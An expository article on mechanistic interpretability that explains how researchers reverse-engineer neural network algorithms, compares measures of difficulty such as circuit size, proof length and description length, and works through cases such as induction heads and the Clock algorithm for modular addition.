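# What makes a learned algorithm harder or easier to reverse-engineer

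## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a learned algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The learned algorithm is the procedure the trained network uses to solve the task. It consists of thousands, millions or billions of multiplications and additions, with no comments or variable names.

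Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a network's learned procedure from its weights. In a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers, compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison is imperfect because a compiled program began as source code and a network did not, so a tidy version of the network's procedure may not exist.

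*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. If a test fails, researchers have to change either the hypotheses or the way they divided the network. This process has let researchers write down the exact algorithm that some small networks learned, but it has failed on others that are barely larger, and it is unclear what explains the difference.

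### A transformer at work on five letters

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If each letter in the input A B C A B is one token, someone who notices the repetition will expect C next. A two-layer transformer can make the same prediction, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

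The transformer begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each of the five positions now holds a vector, and this vector is the start of that position's residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

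Here $h_0$ stands for the token vectors, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ stand for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

Because the stream is a sum of contributions, the score for C is too, and a researcher can work out how much each component added to that score. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this property to study very small transformers without MLP layers, in which the stream contains only the token vectors plus the outputs of the heads.

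Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query by the keys at the current and earlier positions, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same steps. Elhage and colleagues stress that one pair of matrices determines where the information comes from and another determines what gets copied, so an analyst can study the two separately.

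In the example, a head in the first layer reads from the previous position. At the third position, which holds C, it records that the preceding token was B. At the final B, the query of a head in the second layer matches that record, so the head puts nearly all of its attention weight on the third position. It copies C from there, which raises the score for C.

Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head, and found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Induction heads depend on composition, in which a component in a later layer uses what a component in an earlier layer wrote. A one-layer model can only do a cruder kind of copying, in which a token that has already appeared becomes more likely wherever it would be plausible.

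MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function, such as setting every negative number to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Repeating A B C doesn't require MLP layers, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of their models, partly because they had made so little progress in understanding them. This is a large omission, since by their count MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

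The last piece, layer normalisation, rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. The scaling factor depends on everything in the stream, so the effect of one component's contribution varies with what the others have written. For any single input, though, the factor is just a number. Analysts therefore often fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights and still treat the stream as a plain sum, as Barez and colleagues do in the formula above.

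### Circuits and ablation

The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Nanda's glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls the term fuzzy. Almost every part of a network contributes a little to almost any behaviour, so researchers have to decide how much a part must contribute to be included in the circuit.

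Ablation helps with that decision. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, its average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input, and looks at what changes. Ablating the first-layer head in the example removes the record at the third position, so the induction head has nothing to match and C should lose its lead. Activation patching is a variant that takes the replacement from a run on a second, closely matched input, so any change in the output traces back to the difference between the two inputs.

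Ablating a circuit tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Ablating everything else tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and the share of the behaviour that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units to study. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express the original network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

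### Four grades of success

When researchers say they understand a network, they can mean very different things. From least to most ambitious, they may have located the parts that matter, described what those parts do, shown that the description reproduces the network's behaviour, or fully explained its accuracy.

Locating the parts is the easiest of these steps to automate. A program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) goes through a network's connections one at a time, starting from the output. It replaces the signal along each connection and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of all the connections at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it relies on a linear approximation. Both methods identify which heads to examine and how they are connected, but not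 what the heads compute.

A description fills that gap with claims such as that a certain head copies the preceding token. The attention pattern, the table of weights showing which positions a head takes information from, can mislead when used as evidence for such claims. For example, an induction head's pattern shows that the head attends to C, but it does so because of a different head one layer down.

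Elhage and colleagues therefore examined the weights. Their account required one product of matrices to match each token with itself and another to copy it. Matrices that do either have mostly positive eigenvalues, where a positive eigenvalue means that some group of tokens raises its own scores. The induction heads scored close to the maximum on this measure for both products. They warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have them and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

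A description must also pass a test that it could fail. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a string of random tokens, repeated three times, unlike anything in ordinary text. The induction heads still attended to the positions the description predicted.

Causal scrubbing is a more systematic test. The researcher replaces internal activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the description is correct. Suppose that at the third position, the first-layer head contributes only the fact that B came before. Then the researcher can replace its output there with its output from another string with B in second place, and the model should still predict C. Ablation does not test this. A researcher can find a circuit that reproduces nearly all of a behaviour without knowing what its parts compute, or can identify the right heads but wrongly describe what they do.

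Complete accounts are the rarest. Researchers can measure how close an explanation comes by replacing the component it is meant to explain with the explanation's reconstruction of it, then scoring the network's performance from 0 (as bad as deleting the component) to 1 (as good as the original). Barez and colleagues list this among their measures of completeness.

A complete account must also cover the network's mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads in their one-layer models whose weights make some errors unavoidable. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because it stores the link between "keep" and the preposition separately from the link between "keep" and the final word.

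Even a complete account of a learned algorithm may be too large for a person to use. Elhage and colleagues gave a mixed answer when they asked whether they fully understood their one-layer models. There was "no longer any algorithmic mystery", since they had rewritten every weight as a statement about which tokens make which others more likely. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, just one of the resulting tables has about 2.5 billion entries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) makes brevity part of the goal, asking for short explanations of small parts that add up to an understanding of the whole network.

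Nanda's team at Google DeepMind dropped complete reverse-engineering as its goal in late 2025. In the post announcing the change, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that even near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, though it did not rule out success with more time and money. In a talk given at about the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tasks on which researchers can measure their progress.

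### Easy to learn, hard to read

A network can learn a complicated algorithm for a simple task, because ordinary training rewards only correct outputs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), which a small transformer solved with a method from Fourier analysis that researchers understood only in retrospect. Even when a network needs little data and training to master a task, a person may need a lot of work to understand its solution.

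### Why researchers start with toy models

A toy model is a small network trained on a simple task so that researchers can study all of its workings. It has only one task, so every component either serves that task or does nothing useful. Researchers know the right answer for each input, so they can check an explanation against it. The network also has few enough weights to inspect one by one.

The one-layer and two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied were small, but they learned from ordinary text, whose enormous vocabulary led to the table of 2.5 billion entries. A network that sorts short lists of small numbers has a far smaller vocabulary, and a researcher can sometimes run it on every possible input.

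Few people need to understand a network that sorts short lists for its own sake, so it matters whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Asked about this in the AXRP interview, Nanda said he was unsure and that there was little data. His best evidence was the induction head, a mechanism he and his colleagues first found in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Finding this one mechanism in larger networks does not explain those networks as a whole. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism becomes more complicated in models with more layers and with MLPs.

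Nanda also gives newcomers a rule of thumb: small models are easier to interpret, and having few layers matters more than having narrow ones. A plausible reason is that heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot use one another's output, whereas each further layer can build on all the layers below it. Before starting on a network, he advises checking that the next simplest one cannot do the task too. That might be a model with one fewer layer, no layer normalisation or no MLPs, or a plain MLP instead of a transformer. Otherwise the analyst may spend weeks explaining parts of the network that the task doesn't need.

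The rule comes from Nanda's experience of reverse-engineering networks, not from a controlled test. Such a test would hold the task fixed, train networks that differ in only one property, such as depth, width or normalisation, and compare how far analysts got with each. A network with fewer layers usually also has fewer heads, fewer weights and fewer components that can substitute for one another, and any of these could make it easier to reverse-engineer.

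## How can the difficulty of reverse-engineering be measured?

A controlled comparison of networks needs a measure of how hard each one is to reverse-engineer. One measure is how long a skilled analyst takes, but analysts rarely record their hours, and the time would depend on the analyst as well as the network. A computer can calculate several possible substitutes, including the size of a circuit, the length of a proof about the network's accuracy and the amount of information in its weights. Researchers developed most of these for other purposes.

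### Circuit size

If a behaviour depends on five attention heads, an analyst has less to explain than if it depends on fifty. For a fair comparison between networks, the circuits should reproduce the same share of the behaviour. Researchers therefore fix a target for faithfulness and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. The faithfulness of a circuit with k components is

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

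Y is a score for the behaviour, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For example, the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". Y(clean) is the full model's score for "Mary" over "John" on this sentence. Y(corrupt) is its score for the same two names after the researcher replaces the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, which removes the information needed to answer. Y(circuit) is the score on the original sentence when the researcher ablates everything except the k components.

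Suppose the clean score is 4, the corrupt score is 0.5, and a circuit of 20 heads scores 3.3. Then F(20) = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8, or 80 per cent. If ten more heads raise the score to 3.65, F(30) is 90 per cent. If the target is 90 per cent and no smaller set of heads reaches it, the circuit size is 30.

Predicting "Mary" here is called indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent. Their formula leaves out the corrupt terms, which amounts to setting them to zero. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the same circuit and changed only how they tested it. Some reasonable choices pushed the score above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.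 Others pushed it below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Taking the replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average over many lowered it, as did ablating at every position in the sentence instead of treating positions separately. Averaging over sentences before dividing also gave a lower score than dividing first. Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

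Two methods can give circuits of different sizes for the same network and both be correct. Miller and colleagues checked this on networks whose algorithm was known in advance, because a program called Tracr had compiled it into the weights. One of these networks computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The connection from the input to its attention head carries information about position that the head needs and that is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's signal with zeros destroys that information, so by this method the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the signal from another input keeps the information intact, so by this method the connection can be left out.

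Circuit size therefore depends on the testing method as well as the network. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method, so the published circuit sizes can't be used to rank those networks. Even when every network is tested with the same method, the ranking can depend on the faithfulness target, as a study of adversarial training discussed later found. Counting components also gives a head that copies the previous token the same weight as a head whose function nobody can describe.

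### Proof length

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its behaviour without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding. They proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy and checked how much shorter the proofs became as they used more of what they knew about how the network works.

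Their networks were transformers with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and no layer normalisation. Each took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and the networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

The most straightforward proof is to run the network on every input. With 64 possible tokens in each of four positions, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra position multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and four was the longest list for which the team could feasibly run the calculation.

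To shorten the proof, the researchers first worked out the learned algorithm. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a number gets roughly 40 times as much attention as one that is three smaller. Even when the other three numbers are each only one less than the maximum, the maximum gets slightly more than half of the attention.

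The first shortcut uses only the network's structure. The output is the sum of what the head copies and a small direct contribution from the last token. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, the network must be right on a list if it is right on a certain set of simpler lists, which contain only the maximum, the last number and at most one other number from the original. The proof therefore checks only these simpler lists, assuming the least favourable order for each. The team called this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 34 million operations, around four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

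Even shorter proofs need to use the rest of the explanation. For example, the head's attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last token and a column for each token the head might attend to. If attention depends only on the size of the attended number, every row should be the same. The rows were nearly the same, with the pattern of identical rows about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern. A proof can use this pattern in place of the whole table and bound the resulting error. Gross and colleagues tried 100 proofs that avoid the cubic computation by combining shortcuts like this in different ways.

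| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Best sub-cubic proof listed | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour once the proof's assumptions are accepted. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that a shorter proof reflects more understanding. They also gave weaker guarantees, because the explanation was only approximately true. Among proofs of similar length that treated the attention table as a single pattern, the guarantee was usually better for networks whose tables were closer to a single pattern.

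A comparison between networks would therefore have to use the same guaranteed accuracy for each, much as a comparison of circuit sizes has to use the same faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations from any source, because one test covers both accuracy and simplicity.

The result also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately takes little computation, but it lets y take one value in f and another in g, which cannot happen in the network. If g depends mainly on y, adding its average over z to f before minimising removes most of the error. Without this trick, the guarantee of the best sub-cubic proof in the table falls from 70 to 35 per cent for about the same amount of computation, even though the network is no harder to understand.

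A more serious problem is that a proof must assume small errors combine in the worst possible way. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and replacing the finished table with one simple pattern introduces little error. Replacing each of the four matrices with a simple pattern would take less computation, but the proven limit on the combined error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, proofs about deep networks could be extremely long even when people understand the main algorithm well. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case guarantees. Surprise accounting and measurements of error against compute, discussed later with the largest fully understood networks,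 take this approach.

Proof length also leaves out the work of finding the algorithm. The team had to do this before they could write the shorter proofs, and the operation counts cover only checking them.

### Description length

A network that memorises its training data must store more information in its weights than one that has learned a general rule. The length of the shortest adequate description of the weights might therefore distinguish the two, whereas accuracy on the training data can't.

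The minimum description length principle makes this precise by imagining a sender who has to transmit a dataset. The sender and receiver already share the network's architecture. The sender transmits the weights, with no more precision than necessary, and then the data, using a code based on the network's predictions. More precise weights make the first part of the message longer and the second part shorter. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that some code of this kind has an excess length, compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data, of

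$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

Here n is the number of data points, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that affects only the smaller second term. In a traditional statistical model with d parameters, each of which has its own effect, λ is d/2. In a neural network, many changes to the weights don't affect the output, so λ can be much smaller.

The local learning coefficient, λ, applies the same idea to one trained network. It measures how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings that increase the loss (the error that training minimises) by less than a tolerance ε shrinks as ε shrinks. The volume is roughly proportional to ε raised to the power λ, so specifying a point in this region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. For example, if a network has two weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is 1, and a tolerance of 1/1024 requires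 about 10 bits. If one of the weights instead has no effect, λ is ½ and about 5 bits are enough.

Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for a large network, so Urdshals and colleagues estimated it. They made many small random moves away from the trained weights, with a pull back towards them, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They then checked the estimates against quantisation, a practical form of compression that rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. For each network, they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. The theory predicts that networks with larger coefficients need more values.

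They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the coefficient and the fineness of rounding rose together over much of training, and straight lines fitted the relationship very closely (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Some saved copies fell outside the range used for the fits. The estimates also depend on the settings of the sampling procedure and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers. Still, this is the only measure in this section that researchers have calculated for whole language models with billions of parameters.

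It measures how much information the weights hold, which is different from how hard that information is to read. For example, the tables that describe Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models are enormous, but each entry is easy to read.

A short program can also be very hard to recover from a network. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, built around a network that computes MD5, a standard function for scrambling text into a fixed-length number. A programmer can write MD5 in about a page of code, but a university student named Alex, who eventually solved the puzzle, spent many days on the network. He reduced it from about two million nodes to 75,000 and still couldn't see what it did. He identified the function only after noticing that the layer widths repeated 32 times and asking ChatGPT which common functions work in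 32 blocks. Jane Street's engineers had set the weights by hand, so the puzzle isn't evidence of what training produces.

### Worst-case computation

Another way to measure the difficulty of finding a circuit can come from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of neurons, too many to test one at a time, so the difficulty depends on whether there is a faster method that always works.

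In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed how hard it is to find a circuit, under several definitions of a circuit. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a component. In one version of the problem, the analyst is given a network, a single input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are set to zero. They proved this problem NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

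If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still. This gap between one input and all inputs may help to explain why circuits that pass tests on a limited dataset can fail elsewhere. Adolfi and colleagues also proved hardness results for finding:

- a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output;
- a small set that brings about a chosen output when the researcher patches in its activity from another input;
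- a small set that overlaps with every circuit sufficient for the behaviour.

These searches remain hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable. For the smallest circuit of each kind, they ruled out efficient methods that come within a fixed distance of the optimum, methods that get as close as desired in exchange for more time, and three kinds of method that rely on chance or allow occasional failures. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty either. Nanda's advice to start with shallow networks may still be sound, but it has to be justified by evidence about the networks that training produces.

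Finding a circuit is much easier if it doesn't have to be minimal. Adolfi and colleagues gave an efficient method for finding what they call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but it may also contain any number of unnecessary ones. They argue that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, is suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why the circuits it finds are often informative but can include unnecessary parts.

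These results don't necessarily mean that real networks are hard to analyse, because NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases, and training might never produce them. Some of the hard problems can also be translated into satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Satisfiability is itself NP-complete, but programs routinely solve large practical examples. A circuit somewhat larger than the smallest may also be enough for an analyst to understand a behaviour.

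Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have a helpful structure but think the evidence so far is against this, since existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Miller and colleagues showed, two methods can disagree when they ablate differently and so target different circuits. In any case, complexity theory classifies whole families of problems and doesn't provide a score for ranking individual trained networks.

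### Human effort

Public challenges come closest to measuring what analysts can do, because someone else chooses the network. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, thought that researchers in the field mostly picked models and tasks that suited their methods. In February 2023, he posted two trained networks and asked people to work out how they operated and what rule he had used to label their training data. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he reported that the first challenge was solved in early May and the second in late May. Several other people who contacted him about their attempts had got stuck.

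Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, starting at a weekend hackathon. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. They explained in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that it did this by comparing each image with one particular picture of a 1. Of the 200 neurons in its second-to-last layer, 48 responded to images resembling the picture, 31 to images resembling its negative, and the other 121 did nothing. If either active group responded strongly enough, the network put the image in class 1. They tested this account with causal scrubbing, swapping activity between images that the account treated as equivalent, and 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper confirmed that they had also found the labelling rule.

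The second network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn never recovered Casper's labelling rule, a short program involving squares, square roots and a repeating pattern. They found that the transformer's output depended mostly on two directions in the residual stream, each acting as a filter on the pair of numbers, and that the MLP output 1 when a pair passed both filters. Causal scrubbing preserved about 94 per cent of the labels. In their view, the network had memorised the shapes of the regions labelled 1 and filled in the gaps between training examples, so its weights didn't contain Casper's program.

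Casper counted the challenge as solved, "with an asterisk". The pair had explained the network but had not found the program he asked for or explained why the network made its mistakes near the curved edges of the regions. He took the result as a warning that networks may often interpolate between examples instead of learning a compact algorithm.

A later forum post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, disputes this reading. If the 113 × 113 possible inputs are laid out as a grid, each row follows one of six patterns, such as all 0s, or 0s followed by 1s. The post presents evidence that MLP neurons build these patterns by pushing the left side, the right side or the whole of a row towards one answer. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 matched 98.7 per cent of the network's answers. The post's author had not tested the account independently and was unsure that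 it was correct. Casper found it impressive too, and remarked on how different the two accounts of the same network were. Whether the network was hard to reverse-engineer depends partly on which account one accepts as a solution.

How long a challenge stays unsolved is a poor measure of the work it takes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn estimated that they needed about 24 working hours to get the basic solution to each challenge, plus a couple of days for further tests and writing up. Hints can also distort the result. Casper had published the picture of the 1 as a clue, and one person used it to guess the first labelling rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. Alejandro Acelas later designed three challenges with automatic scoring, in which entrants submit a labelling function or a set of weights. Automatic scoring removes the need for a judge, but matching a network's outputs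 doesn't show that an entrant understands its mechanism.

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026) is a more regular series, modelled on earlier monthly challenges by Callum McDougall. Each puzzle supplies a small trained network, and entrants submit a notebook explaining its algorithm. In April 2026, the networks were trained to find the largest number in a list. The easier version used a one-layer network and the numbers 0 to 9. The harder one used a two-layer network and numbers up to 99, split into separate digits. Because the organisers changed the depth and the input format together, a difference in solving time wouldn't show which change caused it.

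The May puzzle was a two-layer attention-only network with 9,600 parameters that counted the different symbols in a list of ten. *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a write-up by one solver, describes four separate mechanisms, each covering some of the ten symbols. Two of them detect one symbol each and add one to the count if it is present. Another keeps a running record of which of four symbols have appeared. In the last, a head's attention to the start of the list pushes the answer towards a low count, and each of the remaining four symbols weakens that attention. Ablating the second-layer head responsible for a group reduced accuracy to zero when symbols from that group were present and left it at 100 per cent when they were absent. Explaining the network's solution therefore requires four explanations, although the task can be described in one sentence. The write-up does not report how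 long the puzzle took to solve.

No published study appears to have compared circuit size, proof length or description length with the time analysts spend. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn gave a rare estimate of their hours, but it covers only two networks. They gave the same figure for both, although Casper confirmed one solution in full and the other remains in dispute. To test the measures properly, researchers would need to give several analysts the same networks, decide in advance what counts as a solution, and see which measure best predicted the hours spent. Monthly puzzles could supply some of that evidence if entrants logged their time, including time spent on failed attempts.

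## Which tasks leave an algorithm that people can read?

There is no tested measure of difficulty, so researchers can only compare tasks by how much of each solution they have explained. That amount varies widely, even between tasks that sound alike. A few lines of trigonometry describe how a small transformer does modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, but the most detailed account of ordinary arithmetic in a language model is a catalogue of thousands of neurons.

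### Modular addition

Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. On a clock face, the modulus is 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to do modular addition with a modulus P of 113. The model read a, b and an equals sign, and gave its answer c at the last of these positions. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

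The learned algorithm places the numbers around a circle, so that counting up from 112 leads back to 0. The network first looks up a sine and a cosine for each input, at a few frequencies

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

where k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to P wind around the circle. At each frequency, the inputs a and b therefore correspond to two angles, x = w_k a and y = w_k b. The network finds the cosine and sine of the combined angle using the identities

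$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

These identities require multiplying a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. The residual stream only adds, but an attention head can multiply them, because its attention weights and the values they scale both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads compute such products, and the other two mainly make the sines and cosines larger. The MLP computes the remaining products.

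Finally, the output weights apply one more identity to give each possible answer c a score of roughly

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where α_k is the strength of each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the remainder of a + b.

Take a modulus of 7, with a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn from the next. The cosine and sine for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97, and those for 4 are −0.90 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine for 2. The scores for each possible answer, with both frequencies at equal strength, are:

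| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but adding the second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, the extra frequencies matter more. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost the same as the right answer, but −0.990 at k = 35. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

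Later papers call this the Clock algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other training settings can produce different mechanisms, including one that researchers call the Pizza.

### How complete is the explanation?

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were sizeable in the table of input vectors, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores.

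Ablation supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent, so what the account left out was mostly noise. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

Some details of the algorithm remain unexplained, although Nanda and colleagues describe it as fully reverse-engineered. A formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, but not the other 79. The team also ignored the path that carries information around the MLP. Cutting that path left accuracy unchanged but nearly quadrupled the loss, which was tiny to begin with.

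In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues later checked the account one step at a time. It matched the network perfectly when they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they compared the values after the addition step to one decimal place, it failed on essentially every input. The account therefore describes how the network uses the numbers better than it predicts their values.

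The network was also unusually convenient to study because it had one layer, no layer normalisation, and input and output tables that did not share weights, unlike those in some language models. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other depths and prime moduli, but they analysed the one-layer network in the most detail.

### The same network can look unreadable without the right mathematics

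Researchers took longer to work out how networks solve modular multiplication than modular addition, though the two tasks seem only slightly different. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a few frequencies often dominate in networks that add, while networks that multiply tend to be biased towards either sines or cosines. Other studies found multiplication networks that used all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm.

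*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the messy frequencies to the choice of Fourier transform. The ordinary transform suits addition, but multiplication has its own. With the multiplicative transform, a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 again showed a few clean frequencies. It was using discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

For example, with a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. The remainders repeat every six exponents, so a network can add the exponents on a circle, as before.

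This is unusually direct evidence that existing mathematics matters, because the apparent complexity came from the analysis, not the network. It also makes failures hard to interpret, because when researchers can't find a short description of a network, there may be none, or they may be using the wrong transform.

### Three accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another. With shuffles, the task is to name the single one that has the same effect as two in a row. Unlike in addition, the order of the two shuffles matters.

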